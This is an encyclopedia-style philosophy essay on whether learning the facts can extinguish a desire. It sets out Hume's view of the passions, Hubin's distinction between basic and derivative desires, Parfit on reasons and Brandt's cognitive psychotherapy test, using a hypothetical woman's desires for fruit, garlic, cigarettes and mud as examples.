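# Full-information tests of desire and whether facts alone can extinguish a desire

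## What it means for a fact to extinguish a desire

A full-information test of a desire asks whether the person who has the desire would keep it after taking in the relevant facts. Moral philosophers have proposed such tests since the nineteenth century, mostly to identify which desires bear on what a person has reason to do or on what is good for that person. On a common view of practical reason, an action is rational when it serves what the agent wants. But some desires are very odd, and the philosopher Donald Hubin (1991), in *Irrational Desires*, describes the worry that satisfying a desire cannot make an action rational if the desire itself is irrational. Checking desires against the facts looks like a modest remedy, because it seems to require no prior list of things worth wanting. Whether it works depends partly on how facts can affect a desire.

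A hypothetical woman, Edith, has four desires. She wants a fruit on a market stall because she thinks it is delicious, but it is sour. She wants a garlic necklace because she believes that vampires exist and that garlic keeps them away. She wants a cigarette, even though she knows what cigarettes do to the lungs. She also wants a saucer of mud just to have it, not to grow anything in it or because it reminds her of home.

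The fruit example comes from David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who wrote that on learning of such a mistake "my longing ceases". The necklace example is Hubin's, and the saucer of mud comes from the English philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Adrian Piper's chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* uses smoking as a test case.

Suppose Edith now learns the facts. A friend she trusts tells her that the fruit is sour, and she stops wanting it. Someone convinces her that there are no vampires, and she has no more use for the necklace. There is little to tell her about the cigarette. Piper imagines a twenty-year-old who already knows that at sixty she will live in great fear of lung cancer, but for whom sixty is too far off to worry about much. If a fact is to remove that desire, it must do so other than by telling her something new. Edith can also find out the mud's weight, its mineral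 content and how soon it will dry. None of this contradicts anything her desire depends on, since she does not want the mud because of anything else.

### Basic and derivative desires

A basic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and it does not arise from another desire combined with a belief. Many writers call such desires intrinsic. A derivative desire is one a person has because she believes its object would serve or contain something else she wants. In Hubin's example, a thirsty person's desire for a drink of water is basic. Her desire to turn on the tap is derivative because it comes from her desire for a drink and her belief that turning on the tap is a good enough way to get one.

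Edith wants the necklace as a means to safety, just as someone wants to turn on the tap as a means to getting water. The desire for the fruit is slightly different, because eating it would be an instance of tasting something delicious more than a means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the term "realizer desire" for wanting something as an instance of what one already wants. Both kinds of desire are derivative in the sense used here, and both depend on a belief that can turn out to be false.

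One rough way to find the basic desire is to keep asking "What do you want that for?" In *Desirability Characterisations*, a discussion of Anscombe, Gosling describes a farmer who wants to go to market to buy a Jersey cow, and who wants the cow because any farm like his could do with one. Gosling also shows how the questioning can stop too soon. A gourmet asks for a nut cutlet "because it's healthy", but he wants healthy food only because somebody has persuaded him that no other food is enjoyable. His basic desire is for pleasure, and this affects which facts would change his mind. If he learns that the cutlet is healthy but tastes bad, he will put it back, while a shopper who cares about health for its own sake may well buy it anyway.

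Whether a desire is basic or derivative depends on what supports it now, not on how it began. Hubin imagines a woman who has so often associated turning on taps with the pleasure of a cool drink that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Her once derivative desire has become basic. John Stuart Mill described the same change in "Of What Sort Of Proof The Principle Of Utility Is Susceptible", the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, he wrote, but people associate it with what it buys and come to want it for itself, sometimes with the utmost intensity. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a modern version from the philosopher Timothy Schroeder. A small child wants a full stomach and a dry bottom, and the mother's presence regularly comes before both. Through reward-based learning, the child comes to want her presence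 for its own sake.

Two people can share a desire, and even a history, and respond differently to the same news. When the thirsty person learns that the water company has cut off the supply, he or she loses interest in the tap. Hubin's conditioned woman may not, because her interest no longer depends on water.

Many desires have both kinds of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep otherwise. If he found out that he would sleep soundly however the child fared, he would still want the child to do well for the child's sake. Facts can also weaken a desire without ending it. In a rational person, other things being equal, a derivative desire is stronger when the desire behind it is stronger and when its object seems more useful. So if Edith learned that the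 fruit was merely bland, she might still want it a little.

Even when a fact removes a derivative desire, it usually leaves the basic desire behind it untouched. Edith no longer wants the fruit or the necklace, but she still wants to taste something delicious and to be safe at night. This is why the fruit and the necklace are the easy cases. By definition, a basic desire does not depend on a belief about what its object is good for, so correcting such a belief cannot remove it. Much of the dispute is about whether facts can remove a basic desire in some other way.

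### Extinguishing, outweighing and suppressing

To extinguish a desire is to make it cease to exist. Several other effects on a person can look much the same to an observer. If Edith reads a leaflet about lung cancer and then leaves her cigarettes in the drawer, she may still want to smoke.

Her desire to smoke may only have been outweighed by a stronger one. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, the agent would act on it when she believes she can satisfy either but not both. The weaker desire does not vanish when it is outweighed, so a person who has got up to make breakfast can still long for bed. Hume held that outweighing a passion is the only way to oppose it directly, since only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back.

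Edith may instead be suppressing the desire, which means keeping it out of her conduct or her thoughts while it persists. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who is woken by a drunken reveler and badly wants to yell at him. This person also wants not to act on that desire, for fear of rocks through the window, and so stays quiet while still wanting to yell.

Or the desire may only lack an occasion. Perhaps the shops have closed, or nothing has put smoking into her head all day. Philosophers distinguish occurrent desires, which are playing some part in a person's mind at the moment, from standing desires, which are not. Someone can want new skates for two or three months and think about them only now and then, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the desire dies and revives each time. (Some philosophers do hold that only occurrent desires are real desires, and that a standing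 desire is just a disposition to produce them. On that view the word "extinguish" should apply to the disposition, or going to sleep would extinguish almost everything.)

A thought experiment helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose Edith takes a pill that makes smoking harmless. If she then goes straight to the drawer, the leaflet had given her a stronger motive not to smoke without extinguishing her desire, and the pill has removed that motive.

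Desires also end when people get what they want. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a collection on the nature of desire, call this the "death of desire" principle. For example, once I have climbed Mount Etna, I no longer want to climb it. They list the principle among the dogmas of the subject, and some philosophers reject it. In one version, nobody can desire what she thinks is already the case. If this is true, a mother who wants her son to have landed safely loses that desire when she hears that he has, although the news does not discredit it. A full-information test has to set such cases aside.

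Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is, and therefore about what it takes to extinguish one. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. On a rival theory, it is to be disposed to be pleased when it seems that one has the thing and displeased when it seems that one does not. After a month of looking at photographs of diseased lungs, Edith might take no pleasure in smoking, or in the prospect of it, and still reach for the packet every morning. The first theory implies that she still desires to smoke, and the second that she no longer does. Holistic theories, on which having a desire means having enough of a cluster of such dispositions, may give no clear answer.

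The outward signs of a desire also fluctuate when the desire itself does not. A parent may be quicker to act for a child's welfare when alert or in a good mood, but few people would say that the parent wants the child's welfare less when sleepy or in a low mood. Refusing one cigarette, or going one afternoon without a craving, is therefore weak evidence that the desire to smoke has been extinguished.

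### Three questions about a lost desire

The literature often runs together three questions that have different kinds of answer.

Whether the desire would in fact disappear is a question about psychology, and it has no answer until someone specifies which facts the person takes in and how. Edith could read one sentence about lung cancer or spend a week on a cancer ward. The two experiences might affect her desire differently, even though they would leave her with much the same beliefs about smoking.

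A desire that disappears once a person learns the facts was not necessarily irrational. Edith stops wanting both the fruit and the necklace when she learns the truth, but the two desires seem to deserve different verdicts. She may have had excellent grounds for thinking the fruit delicious, since it looked ripe and the stallholder is honest, but her belief in vampires was a bad one from the start. In *Rationality and Reasons*, the English philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) holds that reasons come from the facts, while the rationality of a desire or an act depends on the person's beliefs. In his example, a hotel guest wrongly thinks the building is burning and leaps into a canal. The leap may be rational, but the guest has no reason to make it. Similarly, Edith had no reason to want the sour fruit, but her desire for it was not irrational.

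A desire can also disappear for a cause that has no bearing on its merits. Suppose that a detailed account of what lives in mud makes Edith queasy, and she never wants a saucer of it again. Her queasiness does not obviously show that she had been making a mistake. Hubin concludes that we should ask whether a desire *should* survive the facts, rather than whether it would. On his view, if her desire for a cigarette survived, that would show just as little about the merits of that desire.

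*Would the same hold for every possible agent?* Edith's queasiness is a contingent fact about her. Someone with a stronger stomach, or a creature with no capacity for disgust, could read the same account and still want the mud. Hubin calls a desire intrinsically irrational only if its irrationality depends on no contingent fact about whoever has it, and a finding about how people usually react cannot establish that. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. It belongs under this question because it is about possible agents in general, not human beings in particular.

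### Subjectivism and objectivism about reasons

An older disagreement about where reasons come from underlies the question of irrationality. Subjectivism is the view that a person's reasons, and on many versions her personal good, are grounded in her desires, either actual or those she would have under improved conditions. Objectivism is the view that facts about what is worth wanting give people reasons regardless of what they desire. Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that, for an objectivist, a person who fails to care about what really matters is making a mistake, much like someone who fails to fit her beliefs to the evidence.

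Parfit, an objectivist, divides subjectivist theories into two kinds. On an instrumental theory, Edith has a reason to do something if doing it might help to fulfil one of her present desires, so her desire for mud gives her a reason to fetch some. On a deliberative theory, she has a reason to fetch it only if she would be motivated to do so after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. A fact is relevant if knowing it might affect her motivation. Full-information tests belong with the deliberative theory. On Parfit's own view, wanting the mud gives her no reason to fetch it, but she would have a reason if having it would please her or going without it would distress her. The philosopher Chris Heathwood cites Ruth Chang as a defender of a hybrid theory, on which some reasons come from desires and others from values.

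In everyday life, subjectivists and objectivists about reasons mostly agree about what to do, because most of what people want is worth having in some way. Parfit thinks they disagree most deeply about whether there are reasons for having one desire rather than another. Those who hold the simplest form of subjectivism take basic desires as given and ask only how to fulfil them.

Hume thought that facts can count against a desire only by exposing a false belief that accompanies it. Neo-Humeans such as Hubin add that a basic desire may be worth losing because of its effects, as when wanting to watch the late show every night gets in the way of things that matter more to the viewer, but they deny that it is ever irrational in itself. The American philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if it would not survive repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant information, so for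 him, whether Edith's desires for the cigarette and the mud are irrational depends on how she would in fact react. Other writers use the desires of a fully informed Edith to say what is good for her. The positions differ on whether the mere loss of a desire matters or only the explanation of the loss, and on whether anything outside an agent's own psychology can count against what she wants for its own sake. If Edith took in every fact about the saucer of mud and still wanted it, Parfit could call her desire irrational, provided that a saucer of mud is in no respect worth wanting, but neither Hume nor Brandt could.

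## Hume's view that a passion gives way only when it rests on a false belief

In *Of the will and direct passions*, the third part of Book 2 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone can never motivate an action, and that it can never oppose a passion in determining what someone does. He concludes that moralists' long-standing advice to govern the passions by reason rests on a mistake about the mind.

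Hume's "passions" include aversion, grief, joy, hope and fear as well as desire. He uses "reason" more narrowly than we do in ordinary speech, to mean only the discovery of truth or falsehood, so it does not include a sensible concern for one's own future.

### Why reason cannot hold a passion back

Hume divides reasoning into the kind that traces relations between ideas, as arithmetic does, and the kind that uses experience to work out what causes what. He then asks whether either by itself could move a person to act.

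Arithmetic affects what people do, but only when it serves some other purpose. Hume's example is a merchant who adds up his accounts with another person because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he had no debts and no interest in money, he would not care about the total.

Reasoning about causes is more closely connected to action. When Edith learns that smoking causes lung cancer, she may well put her cigarettes away. On Hume's account, the prospect of pain or pleasure first makes a person averse to something or drawn to it, and this feeling then spreads to whatever she believes would cause it. She discovers these causes by reasoning. But the news about smoking moves Edith because she already dreads cancer, and someone indifferent to both smoking and cancer could learn of the link and feel nothing.

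Hume thinks the second conclusion follows quickly. Only an opposing impulse can hold back a passion, and anything that can produce such an impulse could also have moved the person to act if the passion had not been there. Reason cannot move anyone to act, so it cannot hold a passion back either. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

This argument is about opposing a desire, but a desire can also end without being opposed. A month of thinking about diseased lungs might wear Edith's craving away. The argument doesn't rule that out, and Hume's theory of causation makes it hard for him to rule it out in advance. Sandis (2009) points out in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* that Hume holds that anything may turn out to produce anything, and that only experience can show what causes what. So the argument can establish at most that,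 if thinking about lungs does end the craving, reason has not ended it by opposing it.

### Passions as "original existences"

Hume also argues that a passion cannot contradict truth or reason. He holds that such a contradiction is a disagreement between an idea and the object it represents. Ideas can disagree with objects because they are copies of them. Edith's belief that the fruit is sweet disagrees with the fruit, which is sour. But a passion is an "original existence" and does not copy anything. Hume writes that a man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall.

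The obvious reply is that people are angry about things. Edith is afraid of vampires, and it would be odd to describe her fear without mentioning them. The Hume scholar Annette Baier called Hume's passage "a very silly paragraph", and Robert Fogelin called it a "disaster". The passage also seems to clash with the rest of Book 2, where Hume repeatedly assigns objects to passions. For instance, he says the object of pride is oneself and the object of love is another person.

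Most recent scholars defend Hume by distinguishing what a passion is directed at from what it represents. Qu, in *The Simple Duality*, argues that a passion can be directed at something without representing it. On Hume's theory, a perception represents a thing only if it resembles that thing and derives from it. Anger at John is directed at John but does not resemble him, so it does not represent him. On this reading, Hume denies only that passions represent things, which is all he needs to deny.

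Scholars disagree about what directs a passion at its object. The more common view is that a passion has an object because it stands in the right relation to a separate idea, which represents that object. Cottrell (2021) also takes this view in *Representation and Copying in Hume's Treatise and Later Works*. Qu thinks it makes the link between passion and object too loose. If pride were connected to the self only by cause and effect, we should be able to conceive of pride in something that had nothing to do with oneself, and Hume says we cannot.

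Cottrell raises a different difficulty, about sympathy. According to the *Treatise*, when Edith sees a friend grieving, she forms an idea of the grief, and this idea grows so lively that it becomes grief of her own. Her grief seems to be a copy, since it resembles an earlier perception and came from it. Yet Hume says that no passion represents anything. Cottrell concludes that Hume cannot consistently hold that a simple perception represents whenever it is a copy. If that is right, showing that a passion is not a copy gives only weak support for the claim that it does not represent anything.

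Hume himself may have doubted the argument. Cottrell notes that versions of it appear in Books 2 and 3 of the *Treatise*, but not in the later works where Hume returned to the same topics. The argument about motivation still appears in those works in a shorter form.

However, Hume's conclusion does not depend on his claim that passions are not copies of anything. Suppose that Edith's desire for a saucer of mud does represent her having one. She has no such saucer, so a belief that she had one would be false because it would not match the world, but her desire is only unsatisfied. This seems enough to show that a desire cannot be false in the way a belief can. A desire might still be defective in some other way, for example by being for something not worth wanting. Hume's paragraph rules that out only if disagreeing with the facts is the only way to be contrary to reason.

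### Two senses in which a passion can be unreasonable

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two senses. In the first, the passion rests on the supposition that something exists when it does not, as Edith's fear of vampires does. In the second, a person acts on the passion by choosing means that will not achieve her end, because she has misjudged causes and effects. If vampires were real but garlic did not repel them, Edith's reliance on her garlic necklace would be unreasonable in this second sense.

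Hume then qualifies this by saying that even in these cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is unreasonable and not the passion. Edith is mistaken in believing that there are vampires, but her fear, considered as fear, is no more unreasonable than her neighbour's fear of a burglar who really is in the garden.

Hubin argues that if Hume had been writing only about desires, he could have dropped the sense that concerns non-existent objects, because a desire for a garlic necklace also depends on a belief about what wearing one will do. Hubin also objects that Hume conflates truth and rationality, since a false belief can be sensible, as Edith's belief about the fruit was. He therefore restates the view so that a desire is derivatively irrational when it rests on an *irrational* belief.

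Hume also predicts that our passions yield to reason "without any opposition" the moment we see that a supposition is false or that the means are insufficient. This is a psychological claim, and it could be false even if he is right about what makes a passion unreasonable. Well-known cases count against it, including Hume's own example of a man in an iron cage high above the ground who trembles although he knows that he is safe.

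The man in the cage is also awkward for the normative claim. He has no false belief about his safety, so by Hume's two tests his fear is not unreasonable. Many people would call exactly this kind of fear unreasonable. Hume can answer that it is merely useless or unpleasant, but he cannot say that it contradicts anything the man knows.

The prediction is much harder to refute when the desire is for a means, and perhaps too hard. Hume says he wills such actions only because he supposes they will cause something he wants, so they must become indifferent to him once he stops supposing it. If someone still wants to turn on a tap after learning that the water is off, as Hubin's conditioned woman may, Hume's defender can always say that the desire has become basic. If no other explanation is acceptable, the prediction is close to a definition of wanting something as a means.

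### Was the longing for the fruit basic?

Hume illustrates the prediction with a fruit, which he imagines desiring "as of an excellent relish". The example easily fits both of his claims. The longing rested on a false judgment, so it was unreasonable in the loose sense, and it ended when he gave up the judgment.

It is less clear which of the two senses applies. The fruit exists, so the supposition of a non-existent object fits only if the object is the flavour. No one has chosen a bad means to an end in the ordinary way either, and Hume discusses desires for means separately, in the next sentence. The most natural reading is that he uses "false supposition" broadly, for any mistaken belief about the thing desired.

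Whether Edith's longing for the fruit was basic or derivative depends on how beliefs about pleasure produce desires. Present-day Humeans usually treat such a longing as derivative. Pogge (2007), answering a reader's question about Hume, gives their standard reply that believing an action will bring pleasure motivates a person only if she also desires that pleasure. On this account, Edith's longing comes from a prior desire for something delicious.

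Hume writes that aversion or propensity towards an object arises from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and he does not mention a prior desire for pleasure. *Hume's Hedonism* (2024), in *Hume Studies*, argues that pleasure is in an important sense prior to desire in his philosophy. Sandis also points to an earlier passage of the *Treatise* on the influence of belief, where Hume says that believing in something makes the idea of it affect the passions as perceiving it would, though more weakly. If so, Edith's belief that the fruit will taste wonderful may excite the longing directly, without a prior desire for pleasure.

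If a belief excites a longing directly, the longing does not derive from another desire, so it is basic in the sense that Hubin and most recent writers use. But it still depends on the belief and ends when the belief does. Hubin says that only derivative desires can be irrational in Hume's sense. If beliefs can excite desires directly, that would be wrong, and facts could remove some basic desires. For example, a man might long for fame for no further purpose, only because he expects it to feel marvellous, and lose interest when he learns how famous people feel.

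That would still be a modest concession, because the fact removes the longing by correcting a false belief, as Hume says. And some passions do not arise from an expectation of pleasure. Hume lists the love of life, kindness to children and resentment among the instincts "originally implanted in our natures". He says that when someone injures him, he often wants that person to suffer, regardless of any pleasure or advantage to himself. Telling him that revenge usually disappoints would not correct any belief on which his resentment depends.

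### The scratched finger

Hume concludes in the *Treatise* that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" a passion that involves no false supposition and no badly chosen means. In two notorious examples, he denies that it is contrary to reason for someone to want the whole world destroyed rather than have a finger scratched, or to accept total ruin in order to spare a complete stranger some slight discomfort.

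Suppose a man prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. He knows how many people would die, and he does not think that they would enjoy it or that the world would grow back. He is also right about what the button in front of him will do. Unless he has forgotten that his finger would be destroyed along with the world, his preference rests on no false belief, so on Hume's view it is not contrary to reason. More information would not change it, since he already has the relevant facts.

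Hume thinks the understanding can neither justify nor condemn the preference, and the same is true of an ordinary person's preference for a scratched finger. In his view, people still condemn such a man, but through their moral sentiments, which do not come from reason alone.

The example shows how far Hume's view goes, but it cannot settle whether the view is right, because how convincing one finds it depends on what one already thinks about reasons. Someone who thinks that the deaths of billions are a reason to care, whatever one happens to want, will take the example as a refutation of Hume. For Hume, it follows from the claim that reason is concerned only with truth and falsehood.

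### Calm passions

Hume needs to explain why so many people feel that reason opposes their passions. Edith, who left her cigarettes in the drawer, might well say that she had listened to reason.

Hume answers that she has mistaken a passion for reasoning. Reasoning usually produces no noticeable emotion. Some desires produce little emotion either, and we know them more by what they make us do than by how they feel. Because these calm passions feel like reasoning, people mistake them for it. They include instincts such as kindness to children, and a general desire for good and aversion to evil. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), Hume describes what people commonly call reason as "nothing but a general and a calm passion" that takes a wide and distant view of its object. For example, we say that a man works hard at his profession from reason, when he is moved by a calm desire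 for riches.

A calm passion can still be a strong one. Garrett, in *Hume’s Geography of Feeling in A Treatise of Human Nature*, explains that for Hume the violence of a passion is the amount of agitation a person feels with it, not its power over what she does. A passion may even become calmer as it grows more dominant, because after years of habit nothing resists it. On this account, people who have the strength of mind that others admire are those whose calm passions prevail over their violent ones. If Edith leaves the cigarettes alone for thirty years without much of a struggle, her concern for her health may be the strongest passion she has.

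This is suspiciously convenient. Whenever a person seems to act from reason alone, Hume can say that an unfelt passion was at work, and it is hard to see what could prove him wrong. But he does offer some evidence, which is that objects we avoid "from reason" when they are far away produce horror and aversion when they come close. Edith's concern about dying at sixty is calm. If a doctor found a shadow on her lung tomorrow, she would feel terror, and it is more natural to suppose that her existing concern became more intense than that a passion suddenly took over from reason. This makes Hume's account plausible, though a rationalist could reply that the terror is a new state produced by her judgment about the danger.

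According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of her book on Hume's theory of the passions, Elizabeth Radcliffe finds that many earlier writers, even rationalists such as Samuel Clarke and Ralph Cudworth, accepted that pure reason cannot engage the passions without help. Hume's contribution was to argue that reason needs the same help to control them.

### The modern Humean theory of motivation

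Philosophers today use "Humean theory of motivation" for a family of views about belief and desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends a strong version with two parts. The first is that nobody acts without a desire, and the only other mental state needed is a belief about means. The second is that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among the premises.

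The second part bears on whether facts can extinguish a desire. The philosopher Michael Smith, who also considers himself a Humean, accepts something like the first part but rejects the second. According to Smith, a person can come to believe that she would not want something if she were fully rational, and this belief can itself destroy the desire. Sinhababu objects that reason would then be much more than a slave, since it could "raise an army of new desires" against the old ones.

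On Sinhababu's version, nobody could reason Edith out of wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake by giving her facts about mud, because the premises would all be beliefs. But the principle applies only to desires that change as the conclusion of reasoning. If she lost the desire because she felt queasy, that would not be a counterexample, since she would not have drawn a conclusion. Sinhababu also treats the principle as a contingent truth about desire, so it does not imply that every possible mind must work this way.

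Some scholars doubt that Hume held the Humean theory of motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions* objects that his passions have much more structure than bare attraction and aversion, and that the belief-desire model does little to explain why reason *ought* to be their slave. Sandis goes further and argues that Hume meant only that beliefs that come from reason alone are inert. He thinks that moral beliefs, which involve feeling, can move people by themselves. Radcliffe keeps closer to the usual reading. The disagreement may be narrower than it looks, since everyone has to accommodate Hume's remark that the prospect of pleasure or pain excites a passion. They differ over whether belief in that prospect is enough to excite the passion or whether the person must already have some inclination.

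### Practical rationality

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit objects that Hume considers reasons for believing but overlooks reasons for acting. Because people have both, an argument that desires cannot be true or false does not show that they cannot be irrational. Hubin agrees that Hume's argument depends on the unstated assumption that judging something's rationality always means judging something like its probable truth.

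Hubin nevertheless suggests that Hume could reply that he has not ignored practical rationality, because he has reduced it to theoretical rationality. On this proposal, an action is irrational only when the agent has irrational beliefs about its consequences. If her expectations are sensible and she does what can be expected to satisfy her desires best, her action is not open to rational criticism.

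Hubin thinks this reply fails, and he offers a gambler as a counterexample. The gambler knows that each event in a series is independent of the others, and he cares only about winning as much as he can. Yet he bets in a way that would make sense only if the events were connected, perhaps by betting on red because black has come up six times in a row. He does not believe that red is due, and would say so if asked. His betting is irrational even though none of his beliefs is mistaken.

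Could Hume call this a case of insufficient means? Hubin considers the suggestion and rejects it. Hume's description of that case requires that we "deceive ourselves in our judgment of causes and effects", and the gambler has not deceived himself about anything. To count his betting as irrational anyway, Hume would have to admit that something can be contrary to reason without any false or irrational judgment. That would give up the premise on which his argument about passions depends. (Some philosophers deny that the gambler is possible, because they think that what a person believes and wants is just whatever best explains how he behaves. On their view, his bets show that he does think red is due, or that he wants something besides money.)

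Christine Korsgaard raises a related objection with an example, which Sinhababu (2011) tries to answer in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*. Howard, who is in his thirties, needs a course of injections to live past fifty. He agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding the needle, but he has a horror of injections and refuses. Hume explicitly says that preferring one's acknowledged lesser good is not contrary to reason. Korsgaard argues that he must say this because he identifies what a person wants most with what that person actually does, so nobody can fail to pursue what they want most.

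Sinhababu replies that Humeans can measure desires in two ways. Howard's actions depend on how strongly his desires push him at the moment of choice, when the needle is close and easy to picture. The rational choice for him depends on the strength of his standing desires, and by that measure he prefers to live. This account departs from what Hume wrote, but the standard by which Howard acts irrationally comes entirely from his own desires. It also gives no grounds for criticizing his horror of injections, since a man whose standing desire to avoid needles was stronger than his desire to live would make no mistake in refusing the injection.

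Hubin thinks Hume has a bad argument for a position that may well be correct. The gambler example shows that an action can be irrational even when the agent's beliefs are not. But the gambler is irrational because his bets are a poor way of getting what he wants, and this is no reason to criticize what he wants for its own sake. A Neo-Humean can accept the example and still judge basic desires only by their effects. Those effects can also count in favour of acquiring a desire. Hubin illustrates this with what Mill's readers call the paradox of happiness, that people who want their own happiness above everything else tend not to get it. Such people have good reason to cultivate other interests. Hubin also insists that even a desire worth losing gives a person some reason to act on it for as long as he has it.

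## Brandt's view that an irrational desire is one that vivid facts would remove

The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after bringing the relevant facts to mind vividly and often enough. He shared Hume's view that belief alone never moves anyone to act, but he thought the facts could discredit a desire even if the person who had it believed nothing false. He set out this account in "Rational Desires" (1969–70) and developed it in his book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979).

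Brandt's book defends utilitarianism, but it begins with individual choice. As Langan explains in *Recent Philosophical Work in Moral Theory*, Brandt asks what it is rational for a person to want and do, and then what moral code it would be rational for that person to support for a whole society. He is highly critical of philosophers who answer such questions by analysing moral language or appealing to the intuitions of their own culture, and he hopes to answer them with the help of psychology.

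Hubin explains that Brandt calls an action rational "to a first approximation" if the agent would perform it with his present desires and the best beliefs he could have. The action is fully rational only if his desires are rational too. Suppose Edith wants a cigarette more than anything else and has no false beliefs about cigarettes. Lighting one may be rational to a first approximation, but whether it is fully rational depends on whether she would still want to smoke after vividly considering the facts.

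Brandt applied his test to basic desires, which he called intrinsic. On his account, a desire is intrinsic if it would persist when the person put out of mind every thought about the object's probable consequences and every other thought that is not part of the idea of the object. Edith's desire for mud qualifies. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett suggests that Brandt focused on basic desires because they should be the hardest for facts to change. Few people doubt that facts can change what someone wants as a means.

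In the 1969–70 paper, Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would not survive "vivid awareness of knowable propositions", and rational otherwise. In the book, he calls a desire rational if a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy would preserve or produce it, so a person can lack a desire that is rational for her. Hubin imagines a woman who would come to want to skydive if she vividly appreciated how much pleasure it would give her.

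### The terms of cognitive psychotherapy

In cognitive psychotherapy, a person confronts a desire with relevant and available information by repeatedly representing that information to herself, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. As Sennett points out, the name is unfortunate because no clinic offers this treatment. Brandt looked at therapies clinicians were using and kept only the parts in which a patient faces facts and reasons about them.

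For Brandt, information is *relevant* to a desire if thinking about it would cause the desire to change. Facts about lung cancer are relevant to Edith's desire to smoke if thinking about lung cancer would weaken that desire. If her desire would stay the same when she thought about the price of tobacco, the price is irrelevant.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of philosophy course notes, explains *available* information as whatever a person could in theory learn through the science of her own time. A smoker in 1900 could not have learned what cigarettes do to the lungs, so her desire might have been rational when Edith's is not, although cigarettes were no safer then. The notes raise the question of why Brandt did not count all true facts, including those nobody has established. One answer for the restriction is that nobody can confront a desire with facts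 that nobody can discover. But the restriction also makes the rationality of a desire depend on the state of science. Brandt has a further category for people who know less than their contemporaries. As Piper explains in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Brandt calls a desire or act subjectively rational if it fits the beliefs that the agent's own evidence supports, and objectively rational if it takes account of everything relevant and available.

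The person must also represent the information *repeatedly*, so reading one leaflet does not count, and in an *ideally vivid* way. The course notes take this to mean that she is alert, has plenty of detail in mind and feels no doubt that what she is thinking is true. *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires* (Shope 1978) quotes a 1972 paper in which Brandt wrote of "full belief and maximal vividness". Edith would have to picture the ward and the effort of breathing, not just recall that smoking raises the death rate.

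Brandt admitted that nobody can meet this standard completely. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, he thought that people cannot hold every feature of every option before the mind at the same time, so they always fall somewhat short of ideal rationality. The best they can do is to represent the outcomes as vividly and as *equally* as possible. If Edith pictured the ward in detail and the pleasure of her morning cigarette only in outline, the exercise would be biased against smoking. (J. David Velleman, in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), doubts that there is any single most vivid way to represent a fact.)

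The requirement of an *appropriate time* is easiest to understand from how Brandt thought people learn and unlearn desires. If Edith pictures the ward while thinking about a cigarette, the thought of smoking may become unpleasant to her, but if she pictures it in the bath, she may come to associate it with the bath instead of with smoking.

Brandt also excluded the prestige of another person, evaluative language, external rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, all of which real therapists use. Sennett explains that Brandt thought each of these could introduce somebody's values. If Edith gives up smoking because a doctor she reveres calls it a filthy habit, she may be responding to the doctor's opinion of smokers rather than to facts about smoking. Brandt called what is left "value-free reflection".

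### How facts could weaken a basic desire

Brandt relied on the learning theory of his time, which explained many likes and dislikes by association. In classical conditioning, something neutral repeatedly accompanies something innately pleasant, until a person responds to the neutral thing as she does to the pleasant one. If Edith smoked her first cigarettes with people whose company she loved, this could have made smoking attractive to her. Conditioning can also work on thoughts. Piper describes a child who associates the desire to play with parental punishment and grows into a joyless adult with an aversion to relaxation and humour. Someone who has learned to like one thing also tends to like similar things, and the more similar they are, the more she likes them. Psychologists call this stimulus generalization.

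The same theory explained how people lose what they have learned. Piper describes three processes that Brandt relied on. In inhibition, the neutral thing keeps appearing without the pleasant one until it no longer attracts the person. In counterconditioning, it appears with something unpleasant instead. Discrimination, which Piper considers the most important for Brandt's argument, undoes generalization as the person learns to notice how the thing she now wants differs from the thing she originally liked.

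In an animal laboratory, these processes require real stimuli, such as bells and food. Brandt also assumed that thinking can partly replace experience, because a person can stimulate herself with what she tells herself. When Edith pictures the ward as she reaches for the packet, she pairs the thought of smoking with something horrible, which is a kind of counterconditioning. She might also imagine smoking in the rain with nobody to talk to (inhibition), or remind herself that at nineteen she enjoyed the company, not the smoke (discrimination).

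In this way, facts could remove a basic desire without correcting any belief about what its object is good for. Hubin's conditioned woman may still want to turn on taps when she knows the water is off, and her desire rests on no false judgment that Hume could point to. But she could weaken the association between taps and cool drinks by dwelling on dry taps and on the fact that she had always enjoyed the water, not turning on the tap. If the desire would then disappear, Brandt counts it as irrational.

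Brandt did not think that people acquire all their desires by association. In the abstract of a late paper, printed in Fehige and Wessels's *Preferences* (1998), he writes that chemical imbalances in the body determine needs such as thirst and hunger. A thirsty person who reflects on the origins of thirst will stay thirsty. Brandt adds that many experiences are pleasant for evolutionary reasons, since creatures that did not enjoy them would not have survived.

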